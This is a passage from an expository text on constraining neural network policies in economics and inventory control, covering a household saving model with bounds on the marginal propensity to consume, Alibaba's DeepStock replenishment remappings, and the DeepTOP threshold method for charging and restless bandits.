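The grocery test had no exact solution to compare its policies with, but a household's saving problem can be small enough to solve by dynamic programming, which gives a reference answer. Viard, Michaelides and Parpas (2026) used such a problem in *Simulation-Based Neural Policies for Portfolio Choice* to find out what a network's design and a shape penalty each contribute.

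### The household's problem

The household makes 81 yearly decisions, 46 in working life and 35 in retirement. Each year it decides how much of its cash to consume and what share α of the rest to put in a risky asset. Its cash x consists of past savings, the return on them and this year's income. The model measures all amounts in units of permanent income, which is the household's normal earnings without one-off ups and downs. This leaves x as the only state variable besides age. If the household consumes c, next year's cash is

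x′ = R(α) · (x − c) / G + Y

where R(α) is the return on the chosen mix, G is the growth of permanent income and Y is next year's income. The safe asset pays 1.5% a year. The risky one pays 5.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. G and Y are random in working life. At retirement, G becomes 1 and Y becomes a fixed pension of about 0.68. The household can't borrow.

The utility of consuming c is −1/(4c⁴), and each year counts 3% less than the year before. The household is very averse to risk, because cutting consumption from 1 to 0.5 lowers utility by 3.75, while raising consumption from 1 to 2 adds only 0.23.

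### Why the marginal propensity to consume lies between 0 and 1

The *marginal propensity to consume* (MPC) is the share of one extra unit of cash that the household spends this year. It is the slope of c in x, just as m₀ was the slope of the order in the stock.

Let W(s) be the expected value of entering next year with savings s, under the best portfolio and the best later decisions. This year the household chooses c to maximise u(c) + W(x − c). Both functions are concave, so each extra unit of consumption or savings is worth less than the one before. Suppose the household has chosen c so that consumption and savings have equal marginal value, and then receives one more unit of cash. Spending the whole unit would make consumption worth less at the margin than savings, and saving it all would do the opposite. The household therefore does best to raise both, so the MPC is between 0 and 1.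 A household so poor that it saves nothing may spend the whole unit, with an MPC of exactly 1.

Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2019), in *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth*, proved that consumption and savings both rise with wealth when returns, income and impatience all fluctuate. Their household does not choose a portfolio, but the argument still holds when it does, because next year's cash is linear in the amounts held in each asset, so W stays concave.

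W can stop being concave when the household also makes a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to retire early. The lower bound on the MPC may then fail, since a slightly richer household might cut its consumption to retire early. The upper bound would still hold, because it needs only a concave u. Viard and colleagues fix the retirement date, so both bounds hold in their problem.

### One network for each year

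All the networks in the study train through a differentiable simulator. They output the share of cash to consume, so consumption can never exceed the household's cash. This does not guarantee a sensible slope. If the share is 50% at 10 units of cash and 40% at 11 units, consumption falls from 5 to 4.4, which is an MPC of −0.6.

The simplest design is a single network that takes age as an input. A second design uses one network for working life and another for retirement. The third, Architecture C, has a separate small network for every year and trains them backwards, as dynamic programming does. In the last year the household consumes everything. The network for the second-to-last year trains on simulated households whose starting cash spans 0.25 to 115 units. The researchers freeze each network once it is trained, then train the one for the previous year against the frozen later ones.

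Each step towards dynamic programming improved the policy. Viard and colleagues express each policy's welfare loss, relative to the reference solution, as a percentage of consumption in every year. The loss was 0.269% for the single network, 0.167% for the pair and 0.127% for the yearly networks.

But the slopes got worse. On a grid of ages and cash levels with about 3,280 cells, the single network had a negative MPC in 32 cells, the pair in 34 and the yearly networks in 109. The worst slope was −0.34. A single network uses the same weights at every age, which smooths out errors across neighbouring ages. A yearly network lacks this smoothing, and its training objective hardly changes when the consumption curve bends a little. Training the networks in backward order may add to the problem, because each one trains against later networks that are slightly wrong, and the value of savings under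 a wrong policy need not be concave.

### The penalty and its reach

Architecture D is Architecture C with a penalty on slopes outside the two bounds. For each year, training minimises

−J + λ · E[ max(0, −m)² + max(0, m − 1)² ]

where J is the average simulated utility from that year on, m is the MPC, and E averages over the sampled cash levels. Viard and colleagues don't state the value of λ. They say only that it makes the bounds "effectively binding".

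The penalty has the same squared form as Amazon's, but it applies across the whole range of cash, not just at visited states. This takes little computation with a single state variable.

A penalty of this kind usually leaves a few small violations. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, fitted a rising curve to noisy data 100 times with a linear penalty, which is stricter on small violations, and checked the slope at 10,000 points. They found violations in 98 of the 100 runs, though all were tiny. The penalty has no gradient where the shape holds, so later training steps can push the curve back across the boundary. A network that was monotone by design had no violations in any run and fitted the data slightly better than the penalised one.

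Another option is to correct the curve after training. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) does this by fitting a polynomial to an unconstrained network's value estimates, which removes the local oscillations in the network's consumption rule.

### Plenty of data, then very little

The researchers trained both yearly designs on 200,000 simulated paths per network, and then again on 100. They paired each path with a copy whose shocks have the opposite sign, which doubles the number of paths and reduces noise.

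| | 200,000 paths, plain | 200,000 paths, penalty | 100 paths, plain | 100 paths, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare loss | 0.127% | 0.127% | about 1.0% | about 1.0% |
| Cells with a negative MPC | 109 (3.32%) | 0 | 151 (4.60%) | 4 (0.12%) |
| Steps where consumption falls as cash rises | 97 (2.96%) | 0 | 143 (4.36%) | 1 (0.03%) |

With full data, the penalty removed every negative MPC on the grid and left welfare unchanged. The share of simulated lives that did worse than under the reference solution fell from 58.4% to 53.8%, but the average error in the risky share rose from 0.037 to 0.047. Each design had only one training run, so differences of this size may be chance. The grid has only about 41 cash levels per year, so it could miss tiny violations like those Wiedemann and colleagues found on a much finer grid. The counts include only negative MPCs, so they don't show how often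 the MPC exceeded 1.

With 100 paths, both versions lost about eight times as much welfare as before. The plain networks' slopes also got worse, falling as low as −0.73, while the penalised networks' slopes stayed almost entirely within the lower bound. The standard deviation of realised lifetime utility was 7.0% higher than under the reference solution for the plain networks and 6.1% higher for the penalised ones. This small difference is weak evidence of a better policy, because the household in the model cares about average utility, which did not measurably improve.

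Viard and colleagues conclude that the penalty improves sample efficiency. The experiment doesn't show this for welfare, since the penalised and plain networks did equally well at the larger sample size and were equally bad at the smaller one. Two sample sizes are also too few to show how many more paths a plain network would need to match a penalised one. The penalised networks were much better at keeping the shape, with fewer violations after 100 paths than the plain ones had after 200,000.

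This is expected, because the penalty needs no simulated shocks. It depends only on the network's slope at a given level of cash, and a hundred cash levels cover that single dimension fairly well. The policy must also save the right amount against bad luck, and the bounds contain no information about that amount. A household satisfies them whether it always spends 10% of its cash or always spends 90%.

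### Why welfare hardly registers a wrong slope

A small error near the best decision causes very little loss. A household with two years to live, no further income, no interest and no discounting should spend half its cash each year. If it spends 5.05 out of 10 units but would spend 5.00 out of 10.1, its MPC is −0.5 when it should be +0.5. Yet each decision is only 1% away from the best one and loses the household about 0.025% of its consumption. The loss grows with the square of the error in the *level* of consumption, while the slope depends on how quickly that error changes with cash, so a small, rapid wobble can reverse the slope with almost no loss.

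Older work on household saving found the same flatness even far from the best rule. *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption* (1989) calculates that large departures, such as always consuming one's current income, cost consumers between one cent and one dollar a quarter. Those figures come from models of aggregate data. In the lifecycle problem, where each household bears its own income risk, spending everything every year costs 12.7% of consumption, so the objective is flat near the optimum but not everywhere.

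The second reason is that many wrong slopes may lie in states that households rarely reach. One can test a policy in each state by computing how much the household would gain from making the best decision for one year and then returning to the network's policy. For both yearly designs, this gain averaged about 0.004% of consumption over the states that simulated households visit and 0.544% over the whole grid, weighted evenly. In the worst cell, it was about 120%.

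The even average is a poor guide to welfare. With only 100 paths it was lower, at 0.39% for the plain networks and 0.34% for the penalised ones, although welfare had become much worse. This may be partly because the test compares each decision with the network's own later decisions, which can all be wrong together.

The utility function adds a third reason. Halving the consumption of a household that consumes 10 units lowers its utility by about 0.0004, the same loss as taking 0.0004 units of consumption from a household that consumes 1. Average utility across rich and poor households therefore depends almost entirely on the poor ones, even when training samples both. The researchers rescale the gradient separately for each year, which corrects for differences between years but not between households in the same year.

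Wrong slopes caused enormous losses in the grocery test because surplus stock led to more surplus. A household that consumes a share of its cash can't build up losses that way. Viard and colleagues also tested their networks on the same kinds of shocks they were trained on, so their experiment had no equivalent of the earthquake.

### When the slope is the answer

A wrong slope matters more when the researcher wants to know the slope itself. Governments that send money to households want to know how much of it the households will spend, and a model with a negative MPC predicts that some will spend less than before. Keeping the MPC between 0 and 1 rules out that prediction, but it doesn't make the MPC accurate. Viard and colleagues don't compare the networks' MPCs with those of the reference solution. The average error in the share of cash consumed was 0.013 both with and without the penalty.

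Requiring consumption to be concave in wealth is a stronger shape restriction that would narrow the answers further. Carroll and Kimball, in *On the Concavity of the Consumption Function*, showed that consumption is concave for many common utility functions when labour income is uncertain. The MPC then falls as wealth rises, so the poor spend more of a transfer than the rich. Toda (2026), in *Conditional Impatience and Concavity of Consumption Functions*, gives the exact conditions for concavity. The utility function in the lifecycle problem belongs to a family for which concavity holds however patient the household is, although the theorem assumes that asset returns are given and that the household cannot choose its portfolio.

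A network can have this stronger shape built in. In *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space*, Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička (2025) have a network output a starting share between 0 and 1 and a negative number for each step up in wealth. The MPC at each step is the starting share times the exponential of the sum of the negative numbers up to that step. With a starting share of 0.9 and steps of −0.5 and −0.7, the first two MPCs are 0.55 and 0.27. Whatever the network's weights, the MPC stays between 0 and 1 and falls as wealth rises. The consumption curve joins grid points with straight lines, which keeps it concave when there is one continuous state variable. With several, simple interpolation generally does not preserve concavity, so a penalty on the slopes is easier to apply.

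## Alibaba's replenishment system: learning a target stock level

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, used action remapping, which changes what a network's output means, whereas the penalties in the last two cases only influence the output's slope. Alibaba staff and researchers at four universities describe the system in *DeepStock*. By October 2025, it placed the orders for every product that Alibaba owns and sells on its retail site Tmall. These orders covered over 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or more than a million product-warehouse pairs.

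The researchers call tuning a dealbreaker for earlier methods. DDPG and PPO each have at least ten settings that may need adjusting, and values that work well on one dataset can work badly on the next. Testing each choice requires training a policy to the end, which takes about 24 hours at Alibaba. Boute, Gijsbrechts and colleagues had warned in *Deep reinforcement learning for inventory control* that this effort could hamper practical use of such methods.

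### Three formulas for the order

Let I be the stock on the shelf together with every order on its way, and tot(I) the sum of all these units. Let x be everything else the company knows about the product that day, such as its category, delivery time, sales forecasts and coming promotions. At Alibaba x contains 190 numbers. Write μ(I, x) for the network's output. Without remapping, this output is the order. The three remappings are

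BASE: order = max{ μ(I, x) − tot(I), 0 }

COEFF: order = μ₁(I, x) · f₁(x) + … + μ₅(I, x) · f₅(x)

BOTH: order = max{ μ₁(I, x) · f₁(x) + … + μ₅(I, x) · f₅(x) − tot(I), 0 }

With BASE, the network outputs a target for total stock. With COEFF, it outputs five multipliers, four for measures of demand (past and forecast, each over a short and a long span) and one for the constant 1.

An example from slides on *DeepStock* has exactly ten customers every day and immediate delivery. The table shows what the network must learn.

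| Stock before ordering | Output needed without remapping | Output needed with BASE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 |

Without remapping the network has to learn a line with a bend in it. With BASE it has to learn a single number.

COEFF deals with differences in scale between products. One Tmall product may sell 10 units a week and another 10,000. If the right target is 20% above weekly sales, a BASE network must output 12 for one and 12,000 for the other, while a network with BOTH can output a multiplier of 1.2 for each. Alibaba rescales every product's sales and stock before the network sees them, so that a busy week looks similar for both products. Multiplying by demand then restores the product's scale in the order. Alibaba's previous system, in use since 2020, had to sort products into groups and train a separate model for each.

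### The network can undo the formula

A BASE network still takes the stock as input, so it can cancel the subtraction. For any order q, it can output q + tot(I), which makes the order max{q + tot(I) − tot(I), 0} = q. To order ten units a day whatever the stock, it would output 21, 20, 19 and 18 in the four rows of the table. A COEFF network can also order q by setting the four demand multipliers to zero and the fifth to q. In principle, then, the remappings don't rule out any policy.

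Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, overstates the constraint when it writes that the AI was "forced to respect basic inventory logic". With BASE, each extra unit of stock changes the order by the change in the target minus one unit, so the order still rises with stock if the target rises by more than one unit. COEFF doesn't guarantee larger orders when demand is higher, because a multiplier can fall as demand rises.

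The formula does change the starting point. Before training, a network's output usually varies little with its inputs. Without remapping, the network therefore starts close to a constant-order policy, with orders that hardly change with stock. With BASE, the output is a nearly constant target, so the order falls by about one unit for each additional unit in stock, which is close to a base-stock policy.

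Being able to move away from that start matters at Alibaba because customers don't wait for out-of-stock goods. With lost sales, the slopes of the best order lie between −1 and 0, so the slopes of the best target lie between 0 and 1, and a constant target is usually wrong. Maggiar and colleagues' objection that target-stock outputs are fragile is weaker against a network whose target can depend on stock. Such a network can even represent the (s, S) rule in the shop with a fixed charge, by outputting 2 when the shelf is empty and 1 or less when one unit is left.

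### Why it helps anyway

The simplest benefit is that early mistakes do less damage. Suppose an untrained network outputs 15 in every state for the shop with ten customers a day. Without remapping, the shop orders 15 units a day, and the surplus grows by five units a day for as long as the policy runs. This is the runaway ordering from the grocery test. With BASE, the same output is a target stock level, so the shop ends every day with only five units left over.

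The second benefit is that training visits a narrower range of states. In one of the experiments, described below, DDPG places 500 random orders before it starts to learn. The shop orders every second day, and customers buy about 23 units between orders. If the random orders are spread evenly between 0 and 100, they average 50, so the shop has a surplus of more than 300 units by the end of a month. With BASE, the random numbers are targets between 0 and 100, so total stock can't exceed 100. The researchers plotted the states that DDPG stored in its first 10,000 steps and found a much narrower range of stock with BASE. The critic therefore had more examples of each stock level in that range.

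They also found that the critic's error was consistently lower with BASE, even though they had tuned the settings for the plain network. They took this as a sign that the Q-function converged faster. Some of the difference may arise because large surpluses cost more, and a critic makes larger errors when it predicts larger costs.

The example shop from the beginning gives another likely reason. When the action is an order quantity, its value depends on the stock. Raising the order from one unit to two gains 2 if the shelf is empty but loses 2 if it holds one unit. When the action is a target y, the cost is G(y) − 2x for any target at or above the stock x, so raising the target from two to three loses 2 at every stock level up to two. The critic therefore doesn't have to learn how the effect of changing the action varies with the stock, and what it learns about that effect at one stock level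 applies at the others. This holds exactly only when customers wait for out-of-stock items and there is no fixed charge for ordering.

Because of the max in the formula, the order is zero whenever the target is below the stock. Raising the target slightly doesn't change the order, so the actor gets no gradient from that state. In the experiments, each network starts with a bias towards positive outputs, with its level set by tuning, which probably reduces the problem.

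Other researchers have built inventory theory into the network's training signal. De Moor, Gijsbrechts and Boute (2022) changed the reward, using heuristic ordering rules as teachers. Qi and colleagues (2023), whose system runs at the retailer JD.com, used historical records to compute which order would have been best and trained the network to reproduce it. These approaches need a teacher policy or a way to compute the labels, whereas a remapping needs only a formula and adds no penalty weight to tune. The labels are hard to compute for perishable goods, because what happens to each order depends on the age of the other stock.

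*The use of continuous action representations to scale deep reinforcement learning* (Vanvuchelen, De Moor and Boute, 2023) had already used a target stock level as the action, adopting the base-stock class of policies for several products that share ordering costs. Its network takes only stock levels as input, whereas Alibaba's must use a long list of features for each product.

### Small problems with a known best policy

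The researchers first tested BASE on synthetic data. A shop orders every second day for a month, goods arrive a day later, and customers wait if the shelf is empty. Each unit short costs 0.9 a day, and each unit left over costs 0.1 a day. The researchers left out COEFF because the network had only one input feature.

DDPG, PPO and the differentiable simulator were each trained with and without BASE in three experiments. In the first, demand was independent from day to day but its level changed, and the network had ten demand histories for training and ten for validation, which means choosing among training settings. In the other two, each day's demand depended on the day before. One had 20 histories and the other had ten, also split evenly between training and validation. BASE gave a lower loss on new histories in eight of the nine comparisons.

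The table covers the two settings with correlated demand. It shows the extra loss on 100 test histories compared with a policy that the researchers optimised on those same histories.

| Training histories | Network output | DDPG | PPO | Differentiable simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Order | 12.69% | 19.35% | 7.08% |
| 10 | Target (BASE) | 7.53% | 10.66% | 6.58% |
| 5 | Order | 15.05% | 16.75% | 9.54% |
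| 5 | Target (BASE) | 8.27% | 10.86% | 9.73% |

BASE cut the extra loss of DDPG and PPO by a third to a half. It made almost no difference to the simulator, and it did worse in only one comparison, the simulator with five histories. These tests favour BASE, because a base-stock policy is exactly optimal in them but only approximately right on Tmall.

On the problem with independent demand, the researchers tuned each method by trying 50 combinations of settings and recording the best validation loss so far. Without remapping, DDPG needed 17 combinations to beat the differentiable simulator and PPO needed 32. With BASE, they needed 11 and 7. These counts come from one small problem and depend on the order in which the search tried combinations, so the exact numbers may not mean much, but the direction agrees with the rest of the evidence. The saving matters at Alibaba's scale, because the company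 aims to retrain its policy every month and a half. The full procedure takes 75 runs, made up of the 50 trials and five reruns of each of the five best combinations. At 24 hours a run, one after another, that would take 75 days.

With only five training histories, validation loss was a misleading guide to test loss. BASE raised validation loss for all three methods but lowered test loss for DDPG and PPO. Choosing between the two versions of DDPG by validation loss would have favored the plain network, whose test loss was 6% higher. The search had probably found settings that happened to suit the five validation histories, which may be less likely with a network that starts near a sensible rule.

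### When a differentiable simulator overfits

The same setting shows a weakness of the simulator, which Amazon and others have favoured for inventory. With BASE and five histories, it had a lower validation loss than DDPG but a higher test loss. With ten histories, it had the lowest test loss of all. The researchers attribute this to the simulator minimising the total loss on each recorded history, so that with few histories it fits their random variation. DDPG splits each history into single steps, and its critic can pool steps that start from similar states on different days.

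To investigate, they trained the simulator with BASE on 5, 10 or 20 products, each with its own steady demand distribution and one training history of varying length. They concluded that longer histories helped little and that more products helped more. Three runs that each used about 650 days of data in total support the second conclusion. The test loss was 8.3% above the optimum with five products over 129 days, 7.1% with ten over 65 days, and 3.5% with twenty over 33 days. But longer histories also helped a lot with twenty products, as the gap fell steadily from 13.4% with the shortest histories to 1.8% with the longest.

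The researchers didn't run DDPG in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a critic would have learned more from long histories. DDPG also replays the same recorded demand, so it could overfit too. A November 2025 draft of *DeepStock* suggested that even 55,000 histories might be too few for the simulator on Alibaba's data. The final version is more cautious and says only that the reasons for DDPG's advantage there may be different. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients*, from August 2026, still uses a simulator to train its policies.

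### Tmall's own records

The larger test used 50,000 training histories from Tmall, each covering 90 days for one product in one warehouse. Alibaba then simulated the trained policies on later days and on different product–warehouse pairs. It dropped PPO from tests of this size because PPO generally did worse than DDPG.

Alibaba measures the *stockout rate*, the share of days that end with an empty shelf, and the *turnover time* in days, which is average end-of-day stock divided by average daily sales. It doesn't use the costs per missing or leftover unit here because it can't observe how many customers left without buying. In training, one percentage point of stockouts counted about as much as two days of turnover, so the scores in the table add half the difference in turnover days to the difference in stockout percentage points. All figures are relative to DDPG with BOTH, and lower is better.

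| Network output | DDPG: stockouts (points) | DDPG: turnover (days) | DDPG: score | Simulator: stockouts (points) | Simulator: turnover (days) | Simulator: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | +10.10 | +6.13 | 13.2 | +2.10 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| BASE | +6.03 | +6.46 | 9.3 | +2.18 | −2.81 | 0.8 |
| COEFF | +4.41 | −0.41 | 4.2 | +1.74 | +3.80 | 3.6 |
| BOTH | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.91 | +0.23 | 2.0 |

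Without the remappings, DDPG ran out of stock on ten more days in every hundred and also held more stock. Adding the base-stock formula (BASE) improved its score by about 4 points, with or without COEFF, while adding COEFF improved it by about 9. COEFF isn't a policy shape proven by inventory theory. It mostly removes the need for the network to learn each product's scale, so much of DDPG's gain on Tmall's data probably came from scaling rather than from the known shape of the optimal policy.

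The researchers state that remapping improves all three training methods, but on these records, training with the simulator gained 0.7 from BASE and got worse with the other two remappings. Each entry is the best policy from ten trials with different settings, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The same caution applies to the comparison between the two winners. DDPG with BOTH beat the simulator with BASE by 0.8 points of stockouts, or about a day and a half of turnover. The researchers call this margin comfortable, but it depends on the weight given to stockouts relative to turnover. If a point of stockouts were worth less than about 1.3 days of turnover, the simulator's policy would do better, though Alibaba would then have trained both policies for that weight, and the result might differ again. More tuning would probably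 favour DDPG, which has more settings to get right, as the researchers point out.

### A target that ignores the stock

Liao, Peng and Rong (2026), an independent group, tested a stricter version of the idea in *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge*. They studied goods that spoil, with uncertain delivery times and customers who wait. Their network outputs a target S without seeing the stock. A fixed calculation ages the goods on the shelf, subtracts predicted sales and projects how much will be left when the order arrives. The order is the target minus that projection, or zero if the projection exceeds the target. This network can't undo the formula, so the set of possible policies is smaller, and it generally excludes the best policy for the problem.

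For comparison, they trained a network that takes the stock as input and outputs the order directly. They trained both networks without a critic, minimising the holding, spoilage and shortage costs that each order caused over its lifetime.

On synthetic data for 1,000 product–warehouse pairs, the target network's average cost was 0.5% lower than the plain network's when demand was independent and delivery times were fixed. It was 5% to 8% lower in three harder settings with correlated demand, two of which also had random delivery times. A remapping can therefore help even when there is no Q-function to speed up. In the simpler settings, the plain network's orders fluctuated as the stock got fresher, and in the harder ones they barely reacted to stock. The target network's orders fell smoothly.

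The target network also usually beat the plain one on real records from a drinks company, with 60 days of training data. But when goods lasted only four days, every learned policy did worse than a conventional method that forecasts demand and then applies a heuristic rule.

### From a pilot to the whole catalogue

Alibaba started the project in June 2023. In a July 2024 pilot, it used the new policy, trained with DDPG and the remappings, to replenish 10% of its imported products. It used difference-in-differences to compare the changes in these products' stockout rate and turnover time with the changes for the other 90%. Relative to the rest, the pilot products' stockout rate fell by 0.83%, probably meaning percentage points, and their turnover time by 9.53 days.

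The size of this effect is hard to trust. Alibaba picked problem products with a lot of room for improvement for the pilot, although slides on *DeepStock* call it an A/B test, which normally means random assignment. Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pilot. But a badly overstocked product tends to sell off its surplus whichever system places the next order, so the pilot group would probably have improved more than the others anyway.

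In April 2025 Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. This left no good control group, so Alibaba simulated what the old system would have done that month, using the actual delivery times and ordering dates. Turnover time was one day shorter under the new policy than in the simulation for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. Among domestic products, turnover time fell most for the best sellers, by 4.04 days, and fell by 0.64 days for the slowest sellers.

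This is better evidence than the pilot because it covers nearly the whole catalogue, but it compares real results for the new system with simulated results for the old one. The simulation may leave out everyday problems such as damaged deliveries, which would make the old system look better than it was. It also has to estimate demand on days when the shelf was empty, which could bias the result either way. Simulating the new system as well would have shown how large these errors are.

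*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as an improvement over an already tuned system. That description fits the imported products better than the domestic ones, for which the old system used a cruder and faster search. The researchers cite the cruder search as one reason for the larger domestic gain.

Alibaba values the inventory reduction at 350 million RMB (about $50 million), assuming an average inventory of 5 billion RMB. This saves about 13.3 million RMB (just over $1.8 million) a year in capital costs, which is modest for a system of this size, though the figure doesn't include the warehouse space freed.

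In July and August 2025, the turnover time of imported products was 20% lower than in the same months of 2024, and the company told the researchers that stockouts were not noticeably worse. The researchers chose months without big sales events and say that the comparison doesn't control for other changes. A 7% cut in inventory from a reduction of one or two days in turnover time implies that goods stay in the warehouse for roughly two to four weeks. The measured gain for imported products was one day, or about 4–7% of turnover time. Unless the policy got much better after April, most of the 20% must have come from something else.

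None of the live comparisons isolates the effect of the remapping. The new system also had more features, much larger networks (up to billions of parameters), automated tuning, and reward weights that follow the company's business targets. The old system was partly reinforcement learning and partly forecasting followed by optimisation. The live results show that the new system as a whole works at least as well as the old one. The table of offline scores is the only evidence at Alibaba's scale for what the formulas add.

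Three of the seven researchers work for Alibaba's Taobao & Tmall Group, which also supplied the data and ran the tests, and they withhold many details of the system as confidential. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, made the project a finalist for its 2025 Daniel H. Wagner Prize, though prize juries don't rerun experiments. The researchers have published the code for the tests on synthetic data, so outsiders can check the effect of BASE there, but not the results for COEFF, which made the bigger difference on Tmall's records.

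## DeepTOP: learning the threshold instead of the action

Alibaba's network outputs a target stock level, and a formula turns it into an order. For a yes-or-no decision, a network can similarly output the threshold at which the answer changes. *DeepTOP* (Nakhleh and Hou, 2022), short for "deep threshold-optimal policy", presents a training method based on this idea.

### A charger that watches the price

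Nakhleh and Hou split the state into a single number λ and a list v of everything else. A network computes a threshold μ(v), and the policy acts when μ(v) > λ. The policy always has the threshold shape, because if it acts at one value of λ, it also acts at every lower value with the same v.

The main example is a charging station for electric cars. λ is the current price of electricity, and v contains the number of units the car still needs and the hours until it leaves. Each hour the station may deliver one unit, which earns 1 minus the price. If the car leaves C units short, the station pays a penalty of 0.2C². The threshold μ(v) is the highest price at which the station will charge that car.

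Suppose a car in its last hour needs two units. Charging earns 1 − λ, minus a penalty of 0.2 for the missing unit, which leaves 0.8 − λ. Doing nothing incurs a penalty of 0.8, so the station should charge at any price below 1.6. Now suppose a car needs one unit and has two hours left, and next hour's price will be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. If the station waits and the price is 0.5, it charges and earns 0.5. If the price is 1.5, charging would lose 0.5, so it skips the unit and pays the penalty of 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth 0.15 on average, and the station should charge now only if the price is below 0.85.

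A threshold is optimal in the second case because the value of waiting doesn't depend on today's price. It is also optimal when prices drift back towards an average, because an increase in today's price then raises the expected later price by a smaller amount. Nakhleh and Hou don't prove that thresholds are optimal for their test problems. They consider thresholds natural there and, for car charging, rely on earlier work.

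### The gradient at the threshold

A threshold policy is hard to train because its action jumps between 0 and 1. A tiny change in the network's weights usually changes no action, so the slope that DDPG needs is usually zero. An earlier method, SALMUT, from *Online Reinforcement Learning of Optimal Threshold Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2019), replaces the jump with a probability of acting that changes smoothly around the threshold. This gives a nonzero derivative, but the policy being trained only approximates a threshold policy.

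Nakhleh and Hou keep the jump and add up the value over all possible prices instead. For one car state v and prices between −M and M, the objective is

K(μ) = ∫ from −M to μ of Q(λ, v, 1) dλ + ∫ from μ to M of Q(λ, v, 0) dλ

The first integral covers the prices at which the station charges, and the second covers those at which it waits. Raising μ slightly adds a thin slice of height Q(μ, v, 1) to the first integral and removes one of height Q(μ, v, 0) from the second. The action stays the same at every other price, so

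dK/dμ = Q(μ, v, 1) − Q(μ, v, 0)

In the last hour this is the whole gradient. Earlier on, Q itself depends on the thresholds, because the station will use them again later. But a small shift in a threshold changes a later decision only if the price at that time is right at the threshold, and it then changes the value by the same kind of difference. Adding up these effects gives

∇K = Σ n(v) · [Q(μ(v), v, 1) − Q(μ(v), v, 0)] · ∇μ(v), summed over all v

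Here n(v) measures how often the system reaches state v with the price exactly at the threshold for v, counting later visits less. The last factor is the gradient of the threshold with respect to the network's weights.

Suppose the current threshold is 1.0 for the car that needs two units in its last hour. At a price of 1.0, charging is worth −0.2 and waiting −0.8, so the difference is +0.6 and the threshold rises. If each step is half the difference, the threshold moves to 1.3, then 1.45, and approaches 1.6, where the difference is zero.

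Learning the threshold is simpler because one number per car state determines the decision at every price. In the experiments, a car needs at most 8 units and stays at most 12 hours, which makes 96 car states. With the price divided into 100 levels, a policy that treated each level separately would have to learn 9,600 decisions, while the threshold policy learns 96 thresholds. This simplifies only the actor's task. The critic still has to learn how Q varies with the price, although its errors matter only near the threshold. Records near the threshold include both actions, since the policy charges just below it and waits just above it.

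The algorithm departs from the theorem in two ways. It samples car states from a buffer of past records and leaves out n(v). Since n(v) is never negative, each threshold would still move in the right direction on its own, but a network that shares weights between states may balance the states differently. The critic also learns the value of taking the best next action, not the one the threshold policy would take. It could therefore replace the threshold policy if the action with the higher Q were chosen, which is deep Q-learning, the obvious alternative for a yes-or-no problem.

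### Three tests against general-purpose methods

For single decisions, Nakhleh and Hou compared DeepTOP with DDPG, with a refinement of it called TD3 and, in one problem, with SALMUT, but not with deep Q-learning. Besides the charger, they simulated a warehouse and a factory. The warehouse holds up to 1,000 items and buys them 500 at a time, with demand that varies over ten seasons. The factory accepts or rejects orders from 50 classes of customer, with rewards from 200 down to 10. In the factory problem, λ is the number of unfinished orders and v is the customer's class.

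Each result averages 20 runs, and each run began with 1,000 random decisions to fill the buffer. DeepTOP earned more than DDPG and TD3 in all three problems. It also beat SALMUT in the factory problem, the only one where SALMUT could run, because SALMUT needs the states sorted by threshold in advance. On the charger, DeepTOP matched the best known policy after about 2,000 decisions. Yu, Xu and Tong (2016) derived that policy in *Deadline Scheduling as Restless Bandits* from a known model of prices and arrivals. DeepTOP also came first with three other network designs.

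These results show that DeepTOP learns quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it learns faster than a well-chosen alternative. DDPG and TD3 are designed for continuous actions. Nakhleh and Hou also used the same learning rates and other settings for every method instead of tuning each one, and in Alibaba's experience DDPG depends heavily on tuning. The simulated electricity price fluctuates around zero while a unit earns 1, so charging is almost always profitable and the station mostly has to learn when to wait for a cheaper hour.

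### Many chargers and too little power

A station with ten spaces and enough power for three cars has a harder problem, because charging one car means leaving another. This is a *restless multi-armed bandit*, in which each space is an "arm" with its own state, the controller activates a fixed number of arms at each step, and all arms change state whether or not they are activated. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews the field. If resting arms did not change state, one could calculate a number called the Gittins index for each arm from its own state alone, and always activating the arm with the highest index would be optimal. With restless arms, ten arms with 100 states each have 10²⁰ joint states, and the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which is considered stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness.

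Peter Whittle proposed a practical substitute in 1988. It considers each arm separately and charges a fee λ each time the controller activates it. The *Whittle index* of a state is the highest fee at which activation is still worthwhile, and the controller activates the arms with the highest indices. Yu and colleagues give a formula for the index in the car problem when the price is constant. With a price of 0.5, the same penalty as before and no discounting, three cars compare as follows.

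| Hours left | Units needed | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 |

The first car has time to spare, so its index is just the profit on a unit. The third car will leave at least two units short. Skipping an hour would make that three and raise the penalty from 0.8 to 1.8, so its index is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5.

The index makes sense only if the arm is *indexable*, meaning that as the fee rises, the set of states in which resting is best only grows. Otherwise the best action in some state could switch from activating to resting and back, and no single number would describe when to activate. Indexability is thus a threshold property with the fee as the scalar. Niño-Mora notes that researchers usually prove it by first showing that a threshold policy is optimal for the single arm, though many only assume this step.

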